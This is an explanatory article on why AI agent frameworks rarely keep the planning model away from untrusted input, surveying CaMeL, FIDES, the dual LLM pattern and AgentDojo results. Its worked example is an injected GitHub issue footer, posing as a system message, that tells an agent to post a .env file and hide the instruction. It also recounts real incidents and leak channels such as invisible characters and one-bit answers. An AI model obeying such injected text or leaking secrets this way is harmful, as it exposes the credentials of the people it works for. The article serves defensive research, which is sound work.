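# Why AI agent frameworks rarely isolate planning from untrusted input

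## How an agent comes to obey text it was only meant to read

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening a file, sending an email or changing a line of code. The software gives the model a set of tools, which are functions the model can call by name, and runs the ones it calls. Developers rarely write this software from scratch. They build it on an agent framework, such as Microsoft's Agent Framework, or start with a harness, which is a ready-made version of the software, such as the one inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

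Much of what agents read, such as emails, web pages and bug reports, comes from strangers. They can include instructions to the agent, and models sometimes follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Since 2023 they have published designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, but popular frameworks seldom include them and almost never turn them on by default.

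### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt, the text sent to the model, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the tools. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model answers. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the Copilot command-line agent, whose model receives the full history, including all earlier tool results, each time it is queried. Anthropic also documents this cycle for Claude Code.

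*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the basic agent loop. Let *h* be the conversation so far and *F* the set of tools. The model is a function *M* that takes *h* and *F* and returns either a tool call or a final response. When a tool returns a result *r*, the loop adds *r* to the end of *h*, so the next decision is *M*(*h* + *r*, *F*). Whoever writes part of *r* therefore supplies part of the input to every later decision.

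### A bug report with a footer

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories. Anyone with an account can usually report a fault in a public repository by opening an issue, and busy projects use agents to sort the reports. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses such an agent as an example. It can read issues, read files in the repository to quote the relevant code, write files to fix obvious typos, and post public comments.

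An attacker opens an issue about a failed build on macOS, with a believable error message. Below it, the attacker adds a line made to look like a system message, claiming that the user is a maintainer who has already approved access to the repository's secrets. The attacker also asks the agent to read a file named .env, post its contents as a reply, and not mention the instruction. A .env file usually holds settings such as passwords and access keys.

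Suppose a maintainer now asks the agent to sort the new issues. The model correctly requests the first issue. So far, the context (the text the model works from) contains only what the developer and the maintainer wrote. The framework fetches the issue and appends it, including the footer. The loop fails when the framework queries the model again, because the model must now choose its next action from text that the attacker partly wrote. If it takes the footer for an instruction, it requests .env. The framework supplies the file, the model requests a public comment containing the passwords, and the framework posts it, all without any software malfunctioning.

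Both researchers and attackers have done much the same to real systems. Levi reports in *GitLost* that in 2026 the security firm Noma used an issue in a public repository to make GitHub's own workflow agent publish material from a private one, despite guardrails meant to prevent this. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against the issue-sorting agent of Cline, a coding-tool company, as one step towards obtaining the company's publishing credentials, and in February 2026 someone released an unauthorised version of its software. Any GitHub user could start that agent by opening an issue, as Willison (2026) noted, and the agent had permission to run shell commands and write files. The exposure lasted about eight hours, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*. The release added a legitimate program that users had not asked for, but no malicious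 code.

### Why the model has no reliable way to tell

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, and that processing such text resembles running untrusted code.

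Programmers have met this confusion before in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input is never interpreted as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model takes in both as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

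Frameworks attach a role to each message, such as system, user or tool. But they then flatten the whole conversation into a single string, as Costa and colleagues describe, and the role becomes part of that string. Training can teach a model to give weight to the role, but nothing in the model enforces it.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a theorem on how reliably trusted and untrusted text can be told apart inside a model. A model converts every token into a vector, and the word "should" gets the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The observer's error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the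 two distributions of representations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer is wrong one time in a hundred, and the error rate is zero only if the distributions don't overlap at all.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The overlap is plain for the raw vectors. For the deeper layers, where a representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. They also set no lower limit on how small the error could become, so a well-trained model might confuse the two very rarely. Given that assumption, the theorem rules out a guarantee from inside the model. It does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run, so a guarantee could still come from outside the model.

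An attack doesn't have to look like an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted false data, such as a comment that the model misread as coming from a project maintainer. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and injected data in up to 50%. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a subtler problem. An agent has to read data to judge it, and the data can skew the judgement. Someone who exaggerates a trivial fault when reporting it may get the agent to mark it as critical without giving the agent any instructions.

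### Control flow and data flow

The issue-sorting agent can go wrong in its control flow, which is the set of actions it takes and their order, or in its data flow, which is the values passed into those actions. The two problems need different defences. The footer is an attack on control flow, because the maintainer asked the agent to read and sort issues and the attacker added two steps, opening .env and publishing it.

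Now suppose the maintainer gives a more specific order: read issue 42, find the file its author mentions, and post the first lines of that file as a comment. The steps are fixed before anyone opens the issue. An attacker who names .env as the file doesn't change the steps, but the agent still publishes the passwords. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a similar case from a Google DeepMind paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. Someone who can tamper with the notes can swap the address, and the assistant will follow its plan but send the document to the wrong person.

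### What planner isolation requires

The planner is the model that chooses which tools to call and in what order. Planner isolation is a guarantee about control flow. If the user's request and the developer's instructions stay the same, the planner must choose the same actions in the same order, whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted text. Ordinary software has to ensure this without relying on the model's judgement.

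The most direct way to keep an agent from obeying untrusted text is never to show that text to the planner. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that if one model plans and holds the tools, while a second, quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, an injection cannot add a tool call. It can affect a run only through the values that the fixed plan uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that the quarantined model must not determine any part of the control flow. For example, if the plan is to close an issue when the quarantined model finds a duplicate and to post a comment otherwise, an attacker can choose between those two branches but cannot add a third.

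The guarantee covers only control flow, so it does not block the swapped file name. Blocking it requires software that labels each piece of data by its source and refuses to pass untrusted data into sensitive actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) treats this mechanism as the complement of isolation.

Developers often combine other defences that work at different points. A filter scans the issue for signs of an attack before the model reads it, but can miss a footer with unfamiliar wording. Model hardening trains the model to ignore injected instructions, which makes it less likely to act on the footer, but the model that decides what to do has still read the attacker's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes both as heuristics that offer no guarantee. Sandboxing limits what the model can reach, in case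 it chooses badly. If .env is outside the sandbox, the agent can't leak the password in it, but the attacker can still steer whatever the agent is allowed to do, such as posting comments in the project's name. The paper recommends sandboxing every agent as good practice, alongside designs that stop untrusted input from triggering consequential actions.

Isolation has an obvious drawback. A planner that never sees the issue cannot change its plan because of what the issue reports.

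### The lethal trifecta

An injection puts little at risk in some agents. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The issue-sorting agent meets all three because it can read the .env file, reads public issues, and can post public comments. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent this particular theft.

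Access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out are each usually part of the reason for having an agent. People connect an assistant to their private files because that is where their work is. They want it to deal with incoming mail, which anyone can send. The way out is the hardest to close, because a tool that can load an image from a web address can also send data in that address. A mailbox that can both send and receive provides all three by itself.

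Users also assemble this combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, encourages people to mix tools from different makers. Each maker can secure its own product but can't control which other tools people use with it. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination altogether, but for many of them that would mean giving up the agent's main use.

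The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no access to secrets and no outside channel can still do damage if it has write access. In Microsoft's example, the footer could instead have contained an instruction to overwrite the settings that control how the project builds and tests its code.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Most of the published figures on these defences come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for checking whether agents can do useful work while under attack. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 cases, with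 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for the bank.

In each case, the attacker's text appears where an outsider could realistically have put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a language model to judge the outcome because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

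The two most important measures are utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers report utility both without an attack (benign utility) and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effects.

AgentDojo remains in wide use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it. AgentDojo has few open-ended tasks, where later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

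Neither measure means much without the other, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Weak models can also look safe. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are tested, and an attacker who studies the defence may do better than a fixed set of known injections.

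A low attack success rate can still leave substantial risk, because an attacker can open more than one issue. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, or about six of the 629 cases in the original AgentDojo, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one wording may also resist similar ones.

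## The published ways to keep untrusted text away from planning

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models. Willison wanted an assistant that could read an email and add its action items to a to-do list, but it might also follow instructions in a stranger's email to delete the whole mailbox. With two models, the one that can use tools never has to read the email. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES build on this split and add checks on the values that pass from one model to the other.

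### Two models and a set of names

An ordinary program, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the orchestrator, sits between the planner (Willison's "privileged" model) and the quarantined model that reads untrusted text. It stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $issue-1 and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass that name to a tool or to the quarantined model, and the orchestrator replaces the name with the text at the time of the call.

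Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to post a short summary under each new issue, and the newest issue is the attacker's report with the hidden footer.

1. The planner requests the issue. The orchestrator fetches it, stores the text as $issue-1 and tells the planner only that $issue-1 exists.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise $issue-1. The quarantined model reads both the error message and the footer, and the orchestrator stores its answer as $summary-1.
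3. The planner asks to post $summary-1 as a comment. The orchestrator fills in the text and posts it.

The footer reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open .env because it has no tools. If that model follows the footer's instructions, it can fill the summary with whatever the attacker wants, and the orchestrator will post it as a comment in the project's name. The comment still can't contain the passwords, because the quarantined model never received them.

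Sorting is harder than summarising, since the agent has to act on what an issue says. One solution is to limit the quarantined model's answers to forms that can't carry an instruction, such as yes or no, or one of a few categories. For example, the model could choose between "bug", "feature request" and "question", and the planner could see the choice without seeing the attacker's text. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong category.

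Two years later, Willison learned from DeepMind's CaMeL paper that this design has a flaw. An attacker who fools the quarantined model can still replace Bob's email address with another or choose .env as the file to quote.

### Six patterns and what they leave open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six design patterns in June 2025. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits the range of tasks the agent can do. All six follow the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

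The *action selector* is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text in the results therefore can't mislead the model, but developers have to write every command in advance.

*Plan-then-execute* lets the model see tool results but doesn't let them change its list of actions. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can rewrite the body of that email but can't make the model send another. This protection weakens as the tools become more flexible. Even if an assistant's plan contains only the commands for finding and moving files, an injection could make it find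 sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate model without tools, which returns an answer in a restricted form, and then combines the answers. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices would have a separate model decide whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly listed as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. Map-reduce is a special case of Willison's *dual LLM* pattern, which *code-then-execute* extends by having the planner write a complete program before any untrusted text arrives.

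*Context minimisation* deals with the user's own message. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, or paste in text from a hostile website without noticing the instructions in it. The agent turns the message into a database query, then deletes the message before writing a reply, so the message can affect the query but can't directly dictate the reply.

Applied to the issue-sorting agent, the patterns differ mainly in what they leave to the person who writes an issue:

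| Pattern | How the agent would handle issues | What an issue's author can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a ready-made command, such as listing new issues | Nothing the model does, but the model can't sort issues by content |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before opening any issue | The wording of a comment and any other detail the plan leaves open |
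| Map-reduce | One model per issue returns a category, and ordinary code applies it | The category of the author's own issue |
| Dual LLM | The planner passes issues around by name | Every value the quarantined model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that covers every issue | Those values, and which of the program's branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The agent deletes the maintainer's message before replying | Everything an unprotected agent would allow, since the pattern covers only the user's message |

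Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example agents and describe the weaknesses of most of the designs they consider. They say that an attacker keeps some influence over six of these agents, even with the safest design that still does the job. The six are the assistants for files, databases and email, the product recommender, the CV screener, and a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. They consider the remaining risk small for a customer-service chatbot and a coding agent, but don't rule it out. They name no weakness in the booking assistant or in the final version of a medical chatbot. Six is probably an undercount, because the booking assistant relies on a quarantined model to rate hotels from descriptions that the hotels may have written.

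The weakness in CV ranking is less serious than the one in the email assistant. A malicious CV can raise its own ranking but can't lower anyone else's, which is little more than an applicant could achieve by lying. In the email assistant, a hidden instruction in a message can make the quarantined model encode private information in the reply in invisible characters, so even a user who checks the draft may miss it.

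The coding agent gives up the most for safety. In the safest design, it never reads third-party code or documentation. A quarantined model converts them into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The agent therefore loses all the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on when using someone else's code.

### CaMeL checks where each value came from

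Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to address the flaw in the dual-model design. The planner writes a program from the user's request, and a special interpreter runs it, tagging every value with a "capability" that records where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning".

Take the maintainer's earlier request to post the first lines of the file that issue 42 mentions. The planner might write this:

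```python
issue = get_issue(42)
path = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Which file does this report mention? {issue}",
    output_schema=str)
contents = read_file(path)
post_comment(issue=42, body=first_lines(contents))
```

The planner receives only the request, so nothing in issue 42 can change these lines. DeepMind chose a restricted version of Python because language models already write Python well. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools itself and tracks which values depend on which others. It tags *issue* as coming from an outsider. The quarantined model then extracts *path* from *issue*, so *path* gets the same tag.

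Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that receive the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and return a decision to allow or deny it, with a reason. A simplified policy for reading files could look like this:

```python
def read_file_policy(path):
    if is_trusted(path):
        return Allowed()
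    return Denied("An outsider chose this file.")
```

The policy stops an attacker who names .env, but it also stops an honest user who mentions the project's README file. CaMeL can ask the maintainer to approve such calls instead of blocking them. A more precise policy would let the agent read either file, then check who may see the contents before posting them. The interpreter would allow a public comment containing the README, which everyone may read, but block one containing .env, which only maintainers may read. This works only if someone has recorded who may read each file.

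CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't rewrite the program and that every tool call satisfies the policies. It can't check whether a permitted value is true, so its protection against false values depends on how good the policies are. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain these policies, and that frequent requests for approval tire users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

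The split also has a privacy benefit. Reading text is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner then sees the user's request but not the emails or files that the agent processes.

Willison quotes the DeepMind researchers as claiming that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but also as saying that prompt injection is not fully solved. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. CaMeL completed 49: 28 of the 40 office tasks, 9 of the 20 travel tasks, 6 of the 16 banking tasks and 6 of the 21 Slack tasks.

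In 22 of the failed tasks, the policies allowed the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce these failures. In at least 17 others, the policies blocked a legitimate task. The test didn't include the same model without CaMeL, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from isolation and how much from a weak planner.

Writing the whole program in advance also lets software inspect it before the agent does anything. CaMeL applies its policies only when a call is about to run, so the agent may carry out most of a plan before a forbidden last step makes it fail. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks them against rules about the whole run, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close or escalate every ticket it opens. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT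 sends that path to the planner and requests a corrected program.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified version of CaMeL on a simulated security team, with seven rules and seven plans that each broke one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and the simplified CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that are hard to express in CaMeL, so the result shows which rules each system can enforce, not how often real plans break them.

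### FIDES labels data and withdraws permissions

CaMeL's planner writes the full program before processing any untrusted text. FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop but labels the data and runs a check before every tool call.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If the labels are (*i*₁, *R*₁) and (*i*₂, *R*₂), the combined label is

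(max(*i*₁, *i*₂), *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where U ranks above T.

The attacker's issue has the label (U, everyone), and the .env file has the label (T, maintainers). A comment that draws on text from both has the label (U, maintainers).

Software then applies two rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the request and its arguments are all trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is an allowed reader. The comment breaks both rules. A developer can also use the second rule alone. An attacker could then still steer the agent but couldn't make it send the passwords to anyone who isn't allowed to see them.

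The simplest way to use these labels is to let the model read everything and take away permissions afterwards. The conversation's label combines the labels of all its messages. Once the attacker's issue enters the conversation, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every action the model requests from then on. The model may follow the footer and try to publish the passwords in a comment, but the software blocks it. The software would also block a helpful reply to an honest bug report, because the label depends on who could have written the text, not on its content.

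FIDES can avoid this loss by hiding untrusted text from the planner. Like Willison's design, it replaces the text with the name of a variable, but it hides only the parts that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If the issue's number and date come from GitHub itself, the planner receives them with a placeholder for the issue's text. The conversation stays trusted, and the agent keeps its permissions. The planner can still open the variable with a tool called "inspect", but it then has fewer permissions for the rest of the task.

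FIDES also lets the planner query the quarantined model and limit the form of the answer, which FIDES records in the label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text while rejecting a free-text answer from the same source. Each yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence. If the planner receives *b* such answers and everything else stays the same, the attacker can choose between at most 2ᵇ courses of action, or eight for three answers.

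Costa and colleagues tested several agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They attacked each agent with injections that named its tools, and they checked the apparent successes by hand to remove misjudged cases. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack and the number of injections that succeeded in separate attack runs.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
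|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Reads everything, then loses permissions | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Handles tool results only by name, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Withdrawing permissions stopped the attacks, but the agent could then complete only a fifth of the Slack tasks. FIDES did better everywhere except in travel, where many tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text. The reading agent could use these tools freely, while the model in FIDES often mishandled its variables. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Its average lead over the reading agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16.

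The zeros in the last column depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the checks covered every place where an attack in the benchmark could appear. A company would have to work out for itself which of its data an outsider could have written.

Hiding text can also lead a planner to act on poor evidence. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted subject line, and the model judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, then changed the password without opening the subject line. The rules allowed this because the amounts were trusted.

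### What a fixed plan guarantees

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines what an attacker can do to a dual-model agent with a fixed plan. The plan is a list of commands, such as reading a file, asking the quarantined model a question or calling a tool, and it can branch on a stored value. Let *a* be the data that the plan passes to the quarantined model with a question *q*. Without an attack, the model returns the answer *q*(*a*). An attacker can make it return *q*′(*a*) instead, for any function *q*′.

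Because the plan is fixed, an attack can't add tool calls. It can change only the answers, but a false answer can reveal anything in *a*, including secrets.

To identify leaks, the paper compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent leaks information if an attacker who sends the same text in two runs sees different behaviour when only the user's secret differs. It is "relatively secure" if, for every pair of secrets the attacker can tell apart this way, some text would also let the attacker tell them apart in the reference agent. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test, because an attacker could also get the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting.

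In one worked example, an agent reads Alice's private notes and an email from the attacker. It gives both to the quarantined model, asks for a reply to the email and sends that reply to the attacker. Without an injection, the reply would depend only on the email. An injected instruction makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, and the agent sends them to the attacker without any extra tool calls. The issue-sorting agent would have the same problem if its plan gave the quarantined model both the issue and .env to help explain a failed build, and then posted the answer.

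A second version of the case adds tags like CaMeL's. The interpreter marks the notes and every answer based on them as private. Software blocks any message to the attacker that contains private data. This prevents the leak whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks the honest reply, which is based on the notes too. The protection fails if the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages, for example in a public error log.

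Tags can also miss a leak through a choice between public values. In a third version, the plan sends the attacker a 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and a 0 if it gives another. Both numbers are public, so both messages pass the check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, and the number then reveals one bit of them. An issue-sorting agent could leak the same way through the public category it gives each issue. If its plan passed a secret 128-bit key to the quarantined model every time, an attacker could recover the whole key by submitting 128 issues and using each one to extract a different bit, provided the model followed every instruction.

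In CaMeL's normal mode, tags follow data as this example assumes. Its strict mode also tags values according to the conditions that led to them. Strict mode is meant to close this gap, but the paper doesn't test it.

FIDES has the same gap by design. It enforces explicit secrecy, which applies to any two sets of stored data that have the same public data but may contain different secrets. If the agent performs the same sequence of actions on both, their public data must still match afterwards. The property doesn't cover what an attacker learns from seeing which sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule impractical because it would effectively ban almost all public actions after the agent had read anything secret.

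The paper on relative security also proves a result for agents whose model does read untrusted text. It assumes that trusted software carries out the plan and that each injection tries to add one tool call. The agent is relatively secure for any plan if, when it first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The result covers the contents and order of the messages that an attacker receives, but not their timing. FIDES's rule on consequential actions works the same way when the whole conversation has one label.

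If the agent loses its sending tool only after reading an attacker's email, an injected message can go out in between. Withdrawing a tool also blocks its legitimate uses, as a model of a real attack shows. In that attack, an issue in a public GitHub repository made an agent publish private data through a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Removing the tool for creating pull requests before the agent could act on the issue would have stopped the theft, but it would also have kept the agent from proposing a fix for the bug.

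These proofs concern leaks, so they don't cover an attacker who makes an agent damage something without revealing any data. They also exclude the standard agent loop, which has no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow.

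## What popular agent frameworks do by default

In May 2026, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, reported in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed three years earlier. The harnesses named were Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. In the meantime, McKerchar advised security teams to assume that attackers will take over the model and to limit what it can reach.

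All five are finished agents. McKerchar doesn't list the libraries developers use to build their own, such as LangChain, Microsoft's Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit, CrewAI and LlamaIndex. Microsoft's framework gained a version of FIDES in the same month, but developers have to turn it on.

### Possible, supplied or on by default

Nearly any framework lets a developer build planner isolation, since the dual LLM pattern needs only two models and a program between them. LangChain, for example, offers a full harness called Deep Agents, a lighter one called create_agent, and LangGraph, which lets developers lay out the steps themselves when the usual agent loop doesn't suit them. A developer could use LangGraph to store each issue under a name and send it to a model without tools, but would have to write and debug the security logic.

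A framework supplies isolation if it includes those parts ready-made. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection won't know to use them, so isolation helps that developer only if the framework applies it by default, meaning that every agent built with the framework is protected unless the developer opts out.

The table compares five products using documentation from LangChain, Microsoft, GitHub and Anthropic. The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents like Claude Code. GitHub Agentic Workflows run coding agents automatically in a repository.

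| Product | Does the planner see raw tool results? | Quarantined reader | Labels or policies | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Deep Agents | Yes | None documented | Access rules for files | No isolation |
| Claude Agent SDK | Yes, except web search results | None documented | Permission rules for tool calls | Permission rules and search summaries, but no isolation |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | Yes, unless the developer adds FIDES | Yes, in FIDES | Both, in FIDES | No |
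| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | None documented | Both, for selected GitHub tools | No |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Yes, but a filter first removes GitHub content below a trust threshold | None documented | Both | Yes, in public repositories |

### Harnesses that pass everything to the model

LangChain describes Deep Agents' security approach as "trust the LLM". The model can do anything its tools allow, and developers are supposed to set limits in the tools or the sandbox rather than rely on the model to restrict itself.

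LangChain's *Sandboxes* says that a sandbox protects the developer's computer, but that an attacker who controls part of the agent's input can still make the agent run any command inside the sandbox. The agent can also send data out unless the developer blocks network access. LangChain therefore tells developers never to put passwords or keys in a sandbox, and to keep them in tools that run outside it.

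LangChain advises developers to treat everything that comes out of a sandbox as untrusted. That advice concerns the developer's own application. Inside the harness, each tool's output goes back to the model that chooses the next tool. Developers can add code that filters or redacts the output first, but they have to decide what to look for.

Anthropic's software has a similar default. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a README file with unusual instructions, which Claude Code might follow in ways its operator didn't expect. The built-in protection is a set of permission rules that allow a tool call, block it or ask the user, regardless of what prompted the call. If the maintainer has allowed the issue-sorting agent to post comments, the same rule allows a comment prompted by instructions in the footer.

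For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends containers, virtual machines, network restrictions and a proxy that adds passwords to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees the passwords. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that containment has taken more engineering effort than supervising what the agent does. Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also send tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results, for example with a small, fast model, before the main model reads them. Any attack that this filter misses reaches the planner in full.

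Agents that companies build for themselves may have less protection. Microsoft says, without giving figures, that most agents in production rely on either a system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in data or a hand-written list of permitted actions.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature in the Python version of its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026. An agent gets it only if the developer attaches a configuration object called SecureAgentConfig. Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that combine outside content with consequential tools. The company suggests ordinary tool calling for agents with only trusted input, for agents that can't do anything worse than give a wrong answer, and for prototypes that labelling would slow down.

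Once a developer attaches the object, the framework hides untrusted tool results from the planner, blocks calls that break a policy and logs each blocked call, according to Microsoft's documentation. The developer still has to name a second model to act as the quarantined reader. Without one, the planner gets placeholder answers to its questions about hidden text.

Microsoft's main example, the issue-sorting agent, turns the hiding off. Its planner reads the whole issue, including the footer, and the policies keep the agent from publishing .env or overwriting files. Microsoft says this version is easier to debug and the policies are enough for some uses. But a developer who copies the example gets FIDES without planner isolation. The footer can still change what the agent tries to do, and only the policies limit the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later overview, leaves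 the hiding on in its version of the same agent.

Microsoft has also described two different defaults for tools that a developer forgets to label. According to the release post, the framework treats their output as trusted, so forgetting to label the tool that reads issues would let the footer through as if the developer had written it. According to the documentation as of June, the framework treats such output as untrusted, so the same mistake would block useful actions but not let an attack through. Microsoft asked users in the release post whether it should adopt the stricter rule, so it may have changed the default between the post and the June documentation.

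FIDES was apparently still experimental six months after its release. Microsoft's notes for version 1.26.0 describe a new SecureAgentConfig setting as "optional experimental" (reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes*, 2026, under 13 November). In June FIDES worked only in Python, and Microsoft promised a .NET version "soon". The additions listed for the .NET release of 9 November don't include it.

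Microsoft has kept working on the Python version. In October it tied each quarantined model to the configuration that defined it. Since the first November release, the framework has refused calls when a tool's security policy is invalid, and it fills in hidden text only after the policy check passes. Version 1.26.0 dealt mostly with saved conversations. When an agent resumes one, the framework has to restore the labels along with the text, and it now treats stored messages cautiously if they have lost their labels. It also ties each user approval to the exact call approved.

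On 17 November, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the framework's Python package to PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python packages. Both contained code that steals credentials. PyPI no longer carries them, but the framework's repository went offline as a precaution, and on 25 November Microsoft had no date for its return. The repository holds the working examples of FIDES, and Microsoft had asked users to report faults in FIDES there.

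### An experimental flag in Copilot

Microsoft and GitHub also built part of FIDES into the Copilot command-line agent. Users turn it on with the FIDES_IFC setting. The agent then keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after every tool result and checks it before certain actions on GitHub.

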